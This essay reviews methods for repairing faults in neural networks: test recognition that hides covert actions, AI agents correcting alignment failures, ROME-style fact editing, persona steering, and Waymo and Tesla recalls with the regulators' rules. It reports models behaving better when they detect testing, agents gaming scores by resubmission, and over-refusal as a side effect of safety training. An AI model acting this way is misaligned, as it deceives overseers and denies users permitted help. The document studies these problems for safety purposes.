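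Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but takes covert actions in 4% of all other situations. Its measured rate of covert actions would be 0.1 × 4%, or 0.4%, but its rate in service would be 4% if nothing there looked like a test. A second model that takes covert actions in 0.4% of all situations would get the same test result. To tell the two apart, developers would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real use, or change only the signs of testing and compare the results, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did with the models' reasoning.

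Changing the written reasoning works only if a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, and signs of testing could affect its behaviour without appearing there. The training reduced misbehaviour across many kinds of task, which is encouraging, but the reduction in real use could be much smaller than 97%.

### Ten faults and the tests held back

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used teams of AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that would correct ten kinds of misbehaviour. These included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, power seeking, reward hacking and prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in the material the model is reading). Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already used an agent to reduce sycophancy,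 political bias and one type of jailbreak (a request worded to get around a model's safety training).

The models under repair had between two and seven billion parameters, and each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use any test data. For each fault they tried to improve three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) together. If a model scored b before training and s afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, then

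share of the gap closed = (s − b) / (1 − b).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the improvements across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by improving only one.

The agents' best method against deception, for example, trained the model to keep to its own answer when a user pressed it to say something else, and to correct false statements in text it was asked to continue. A model trained only on such examples might learn to contradict whatever it is given. The agents therefore paired each false statement with a true one in the same setting and trained the model to continue from the true one. Because the paired statements differed only in whether they were true, the model had to learn to respond to that difference.

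For each fault, Chen and colleagues then tested the repair on a benchmark that the agents had not seen, from a new subject, scenario or type of task. For example, they tested the deception repair on a different deception benchmark and the prompt-injection repair on tasks with tools. For all ten faults, the method with the best score on the agents' own benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-back one. The repairs also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained.

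Another test used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario, holds a conversation with the model under test, and grades the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The repaired models scored better than the originals for almost every fault and conversation length. In three-turn conversations, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the deception score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7. The deception repair carried over to new conversations, but much of the fault remained.

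These are good results, and the tests are more varied than in most studies of repair. They cover new examples of each fault but no new faults. Chen and colleagues chose each held-back benchmark to test the same mechanism as the ones used for the repair. They explain that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different problems, and that fixing one need not fix the other. For power seeking and privacy, the held-back test was another part of a benchmark that the agents had already used. A blog version of the study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper more fairly limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures.

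How well a repair carried over to other tests also depended on the variety of tests used to develop it. When the agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark all improved results on their own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero.

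### What the ten repairs cost

Chen and colleagues checked for side effects by testing general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow detailed instructions. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Knowledge scores held up in eight repairs and mathematics scores in seven, but mathematics fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking repair. These results are less reassuring than the study's summary, in which Anthropic wrote that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

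Each of these falls is within the margin of error for a test of 200 prompts, but all ten scores would rarely fall by chance. A model usually passed the check unless its score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points, so the check could detect only large losses. If the falls are real, the repairs replaced some of the original misbehaviour with a failure to do what users ask.

Refusing too much is a more familiar kind of displacement. In the jailbreak experiments, the methods that made the model refuse harmless requests too often closed far more of the gap than the others: 80.1% against 28.6% on one benchmark, and 95.2% against 43.1% on another. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Developers who tested only harmful requests would have chosen these methods.

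Two longer experiments, on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, tested whether reducing some faults made others worse. For a week, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm together, including harassment and encouragement of self-harm. The ten reductions were largely compatible, and 116 of 340 attempts on the smaller model achieved all of them. With the best acceptable method, the average Petri score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 in the larger one.

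The trade-off was between safety and helpfulness. On the smaller model, the best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6 overall, while another scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests. Every method that scored between these two also refused too many. The accepted method only just passed the refusal check, so it may still refuse slightly more harmless requests than the original model. A limit on refusals therefore prevents one kind of displacement but leaves more of the original harm.

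The agents also worked on a model close to commercial use. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version, and needed only about 2,400 training examples. The agents used the same kind of audit to choose the best attempt, so the 65% is probably somewhat inflated.

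Some agents also tried to improve their scores without improving the model. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that honest mistakes are also dangerous. Where neither people nor agents can judge the work reliably, automated research could produce convincing results with unnoticed errors. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this problem by relying on benchmarks, but somebody has to discover a fault before anyone can build a benchmark for it. They also did not test whether their repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

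### Changing one fact in one matrix

Developers can also change a language model's parameters directly. The best-known methods locate the part of the model that supplies a fact and edit that part. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced one of these methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in 2022. It can, for instance, make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome instead of Paris.

To locate the fact, the method distorts the model's internal values for the words "Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris". It then restores the original values one place at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the values that mattered most were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Each of these layers multiplies a list of values k, which depends on the subject, by a matrix W and passes the result to later layers.

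ROME then searches for a result v* that would make the model answer "Rome", and changes W so that the tower's own list k* produces v*. Many changes to W would do this, so the method picks the one that disturbs ordinary text least. If C is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of text, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other list k, the edit changes the result by the same correction, scaled by k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. Without C, this would be the feature-overlap formula for the smallest edit to a last layer.

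Suppose k has only two entries and k* = (1, 1). In ordinary text the two entries vary independently around zero, with average squares of 4 and 1. The smallest edit would apply half of the correction to k = (1, 0) and half to k = (0, 1). ROME applies 20% to the first and 80% to the second. This shifts the side effects towards the entry that tends to be smaller in ordinary text, but cannot eliminate them.

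The edit also works only where the model uses k*. For example, the question "Which famous tower stands in Rome?" doesn't contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so the edit may not affect the answer.

### How well edits hold up in use

Researchers judge such edits by three measures, which *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* (2025) calls efficacy, generalization and specificity. Efficacy is whether the edit changes the chosen fact, generalization is whether the change carries over to other wordings of the same question, and specificity is whether other facts stay the same. The last two correspond to repair generalisation and the absence of drawdown.

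Early results looked almost perfect, partly because of how researchers ran the tests. They used teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct answer so far and asks only for the next token. In real use, a mistake in one token affects the tokens after it, but teacher forcing prevents this. Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gets each one right 80% of the time if the earlier ones are right. Its average score under teacher forcing is 80%, but it writes the whole answer correctly only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the time.

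*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the two procedures and found that every editing method did worse when the model had to write its own answer, with the weakest methods losing the most. In realistic tests with one edit at a time, the methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with the more than 95% reported in earlier work.

Repeated edits are harder still. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that small unintended changes add up and that a later edit can overwrite an earlier one. If each edit spoiled only one in 1,000 of the model's other facts, chosen at random, about 37% would survive 1,000 edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* found that existing methods failed badly after about 1,000 edits.

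The results depend on the method and the number of edits. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) tested edited models on two general language tasks as well as on the edited facts. MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads many edits over several layers, did well with large numbers of edits and disturbed the general tasks less than competing methods. With fewer edits, putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the parameters unchanged worked better. This can't damage other facts, but the old fact remains in the model and may return when the prompt changes.

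Damage to related facts is also difficult to measure. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) reports that, on about half of the facts in one test set, an unedited Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters scored 0% by one measure of accuracy and 81.2% by another. A low score after an edit may therefore have nothing to do with the edit. Even if developers ask the same questions before and after the edit, they can't tell whether it would have damaged a related fact that the model already got wrong.

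These methods can correct a dangerous false statement, such as a wrong dose for a named drug. They are less suited to faults such as deception or sycophancy, which can arise with any subject and so have no single k* to edit.

### Suppressing internal features

For faults of that kind, researchers look for a direction in the model's internal values that becomes active when the model misbehaves. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the values in one layer into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction d. Steering adds a multiple of d to the layer's values h, giving h + αd, which strengthens the feature if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative.

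Researchers compared GPT-4o before and after training it on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen, steered the model with each, and found ten that strongly controlled malicious behaviour. Strengthening the most influential one, which they called a "toxic persona", made the original model malicious. Weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in models trained on various kinds of bad examples. They limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

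Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. By steering a single feature, they could make an aligned model misbehave up to 62% of the time, or return a misaligned model almost to its original rate of misbehaviour. Since steering the feature can either raise or lower misbehaviour, the feature very probably helps to cause it. This also helps to explain why a few hundred harmless examples can reverse so much misbehaviour, since one internal change may affect many kinds of answer.

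However, steering a finished model leaves the fault in the parameters, as adding a step to the output does, so the misbehaviour returns if someone switches the steering off. Wang and colleagues found ten features that could each produce misbehaviour, so suppressing one may leave others able to produce it. A good test would be to take one of the conditional cases, suppress the toxic persona in a model trained on insecure code, and then ask for answers as Python strings.

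Developers can also use steering to guide retraining, which changes the parameters. Chen and colleagues' agents steered a copy of the model away from sycophantic answers and trained the original to imitate that copy. This closed 26.4% of the gap on the agents' benchmarks. Ordinary training on example answers closed at most 6.0%, and training the model to imitate an unsteered, frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from imitation, and steering added to it. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once and did not compare the versions on held-back tests.

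Steering or suppression during training on bad examples can prevent a fault or make it worse. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on insecure code while blocking a persona direction. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, blocking this direction reduced broad misbehaviour from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model still learned the coding task. Blocking a random direction left the rate at 4.4%, so the effect depended on choosing the right direction. When they trained all the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model, blocking the persona direction reduced the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%.

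But when they steered a smaller model away from the persona during full training on bad medical examples, misbehaviour rose from about 24% to 51%. The training may have compensated for the steering by strengthening the persona in the parameters, with the effect becoming visible once the steering stopped. The increase comes from a single training run on a model with seven billion parameters. Blocking the direction completely during the same kind of training on the same examples reduced misbehaviour.

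## What happened after fixes to systems in service

Vehicle recalls test a fix on public roads, where nobody chooses the inputs as they do for a benchmark. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls in the United States. A software recall usually means an update sent wirelessly to the cars. If failures continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy worked. It has opened one into Waymo's driverless taxis and another into Tesla's Autopilot.

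### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such a bus but drove on before it had finished loading or unloading.

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In a release dated August 20, Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off to clear the path. Critics of retraining worry about this kind of side effect, where changing one part of a system makes another part malfunction, although Waymo didn't disclose whether the change involved retraining.

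The first known case was on September 22. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of illegal passes. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, before filing the recall on December 10. With the new software, keeping out of a bus's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for it. That sounds like manual assertion, since a person decided which of two aims should come first. But developers could achieve the same result with a written rule or with a penalty during training, and Waymo didn't specify which it used. The update also changed other behaviour around school buses.

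The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, provided the most detailed public count. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the first 19 passes to between August 19 and November 14, before Waymo had finished installing the fix. The district's lawyers gave the same total in a November 20 letter, Austin Independent School District's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They had learned of three of the 19 only in the two days before, so reports can lag behind events.

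After Waymo announced the fix, the school district issued a 20th citation for illegally passing a school bus, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The total was 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, although Education Week (2026) gave 23 later that month. Talk1370 reported another illegal pass on March 25, 2026.

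These figures show that the failure continued, but there were too few passes to tell whether it became rarer. The first 19 passes occurred over about 64 weekdays, or one every 3.4 days. If all of the next five happened after the fix, and school holidays took up three weeks, they occurred over about 28 school days, or one every 5.6 days, which is a 40% lower rate. If the fix had changed nothing, a fall at least this large would still happen by chance about one time in five.

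The comparison also assumes that the cars met stopped school buses equally often in both periods. In October 2025 NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week across all its cities, but the comparison depends on the number of encounters with stopped buses. The failure rate per encounter fell by more than 40% if Waymo added cars in Austin over the winter, and by less if it ran fewer cars at school hours.

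Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault it had found, all dated between September 25 and November 14. Austin alone had reported 19 passes by then, and the earliest came before the faulty release was in wide use. Some of the passes not linked to the fault may therefore have had a different cause, which even a perfect repair of this fault would not have fixed.

Changing the network's priorities could not have prevented one of the illegal passes that came after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on an Austin street. The car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop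 arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally. The NTSB's account is preliminary, but it points to a person's mistake and to a system that relied on that person's answer.

In December Waymo also collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise them and respond to their signals, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. A district police official complained that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers seldom reoffend after a ticket. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a ticket goes to one driver and the district was counting passes by a whole fleet. But an update reaches every car, so people reasonably expect one correction to work everywhere.

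NHTSA opened its recall query on November 6, 2026. Most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix on November 17, 2025, but NHTSA published no total. The fix did not end the failures, but it may still have reduced their rate, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. Suppose the cars had passed eight buses a month for three months before the fix and four a month for nine months after it. The rate would have halved, yet 36 of the 60 incidents would have come after the fix.

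Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, and later changes may have worked where the first did not. However, the period includes the summer holidays, and a pass that no camera records leads to no citation. The 3/n bound could give a limit on the failure rate from a clean record, but only with the number of encounters, which neither Waymo's statement nor NHTSA's announcement includes.

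Waymo issued a separate recall in 2026 because its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim remedy while its engineers worked on a permanent one. Restrictions like these leave the fault in the software but make the inputs that trigger it less common.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

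Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver must constantly supervise it. NHTSA investigated whether it did enough to keep drivers attentive and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars. NHTSA closed the investigation the following April, after concluding that Autopilot's controls and warnings were inadequate in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision.

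On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes of cars that already had the remedy. The agency's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), divides them into three types. In nine crashes, the car hit a vehicle, object or person ahead. In six, it lost grip on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while cruise control stayed on.

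The remedy had five parts. Tesla made the warnings larger on two models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and tightened its attention checks near traffic controls away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added a setting that made accidentally cancelling automatic steering more obvious by ending cruise control too. But this setting was off by default on cars already on the road, and NHTSA's testers found that a driver could change it while driving. When the testers covered the camera inside the car, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the remedy.

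The tests are stronger evidence against the remedy than the crash count. Twenty crashes in about four months may or may not be an improvement, depending on how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage, with separate figures for cars with and without the remedy. Even those figures might not isolate the remedy's effect, because Tesla had also released updates outside the recall, including one to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning.

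By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), so slow installation doesn't explain the doubts. NHTSA appears not to have published a conclusion to its query. Any conclusion will reveal little about repairing neural networks, because the recall concerned how Autopilot supervises the driver.

### Fixes that may have held

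The clearest success involved a fault in electronics. Some Tesla cars could lose power steering when excess voltage overstressed parts on a circuit board, and Tesla released software to prevent it. The EV Report describes how complaints fell after the release and NHTSA closed its investigation. This is better evidence than a company's own assurance because NHTSA checked both owners' complaints and Tesla's field data. But engineers can trace an overvoltage to a component and know what the voltage should be, whereas they can seldom trace a neural network's fault to particular parameters or know what values those should have.

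Tesla's updates to "Actually Smart Summon", which lets owners move a parked car by phone, are a case closer to network repair. Cars using the feature had hit parked vehicles, garage doors and gates. The updates were meant to improve how the cars detect obstacles, notice blocked cameras and respond to moving objects such as gates. NHTSA then closed its investigation of about 2.59 million cars. *САЩ прекратиха разследване срещу Tesla за дефект в 2.6 млн. коли*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, describes the incidents as rare, low-speed and without injuries. NHTSA said that closing the case did not mean there was no defect.

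Neural networks probably do much of the obstacle detection in these cars, so the updates may include a successful repair. But NHTSA's reasons were more about how rare and minor the incidents were than about any measured fall in incidents after the updates. None of these is a confirmed case of developers finding a fault in a neural network, repairing it and showing in service that the failures had stopped.

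### What regulators ask of a changed network

American car makers don't need NHTSA's approval before they install a software fix. The maker designs the fix and reports it, and NHTSA investigates if it has reason to think the fix failed. Regulators of medical devices and aircraft ask for more evidence in advance.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Its guidance on software changes is more lenient when a change only returns the device to the specification that the FDA cleared. Correcting one line of ordinary code can qualify, but retraining a network qualifies less easily because it also changes outputs that already met the specification.

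A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get permission for changes before making them. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes each change, explains how it will make and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks, including how changes might interact. For a network that detects bleeding in brain scans, for example, the plan might allow retraining on images from a new scanner. The manufacturer would set performance targets in advance and test the new version on scans kept out of training. If the new version missed a target, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan.

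The FDA asks for a description of retraining methods because it expects most changes to networks to involve retraining. It doesn't offer an easier route for direct edits. A manufacturer that wanted to calculate new weights would have to describe the method in its plan and meet the same kind of performance targets. The greater difficulty is that a plan covers only foreseen changes. A manufacturer can plan for a new scanner, but an unforeseen fault may well need a new submission, however the manufacturer repairs it.

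The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. The second issue of its concept paper appeared in March 2024, and in November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work. The approach applies to networks that stop learning before approval, so SCANN, which the York group designed to keep learning in flight, would not qualify. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They estimate how well the network will perform on new data, then check the estimate on a separate test set. They also test whether small disturbances to the input change the output, and they verify the network again once it is running on the aircraft's hardware.

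Any change to the weights of an approved network is a change to the aircraft's design. Under EU aviation rules, the designer must classify it as minor or major and work out which earlier evidence it affects. Retraining would probably mean repeating most of the learning assurance, since the data, the training process and the model may all have changed. EASA has no separate category for direct edits made as repairs. The closest match is its treatment of changes such as pruning, which removes connections from a trained network to save computing time. Developers must document these changes and assess their effect on the network's behaviour. A small direct edit might therefore need less new evidence than retraining, but only if the developers can show that its effects are small.

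The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It adds guidance on AI to two existing standards, one on malfunctions and the other on systems that work as designed but still perform inadequately. Developers who follow it build a safety argument for the AI system, monitor the system in use, and revisit the argument when they find a problem or change the system. They also repeat the data checks, training and tests that the change affects. The rules are no lighter for direct edits than for retraining, so developers decide how much to retest by analyzing each change. Following the document is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, does not require it.

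### How far a repair guarantee meets these demands

A repair method can at best prove that the network meets the specified constraints, but all three frameworks require evidence about the whole range of intended use. If a solver corrects a medical network on 100 listed scans, the manufacturer still has to show that the network finds disease in new patients and doesn't raise more false alarms. A proof covering a region of inputs would help more, but the set of scans that show a bleed is as hard to define by formula as the set of images that contain a pedestrian.

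Repair methods are most useful for showing which earlier evidence still applies after a fix. Fu and Li's locality theorem could let an aircraft developer avoid repeating tests away from the patch, if EASA accepts the proof and the network runs on the real hardware as the proof assumes. After retraining, the developer would usually have to measure side effects across the whole operating range. Waymo's August 2025 release shows why retesting should extend beyond the network: the trouble began when an older feature reacted to new predictions.

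The January 12 incident suggests another gap in what a proof can cover. Suppose Waymo had proved that its software never drives past a bus once it has classified the bus's signals as active. Even if the proof were correct, the car would still have driven on, because the remote worker's answer ruled out that classification. To cover the incident, the constraint would have to refer to whether the signals were actually active, which the software can determine only from its sensors and from remote workers.

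None of the three frameworks sets a minimum for repair generalisation or a general limit on drawdown. The FDA's comes closest, because a manufacturer has to commit to performance targets before seeing the results. But a manufacturer can meet a target for average accuracy while related faults remain, especially if they are rare. Waymo could have checked for such faults by testing its November update on every kind of illegal pass that the Austin cameras had recorded, including those it had not linked to the fault it was fixing.
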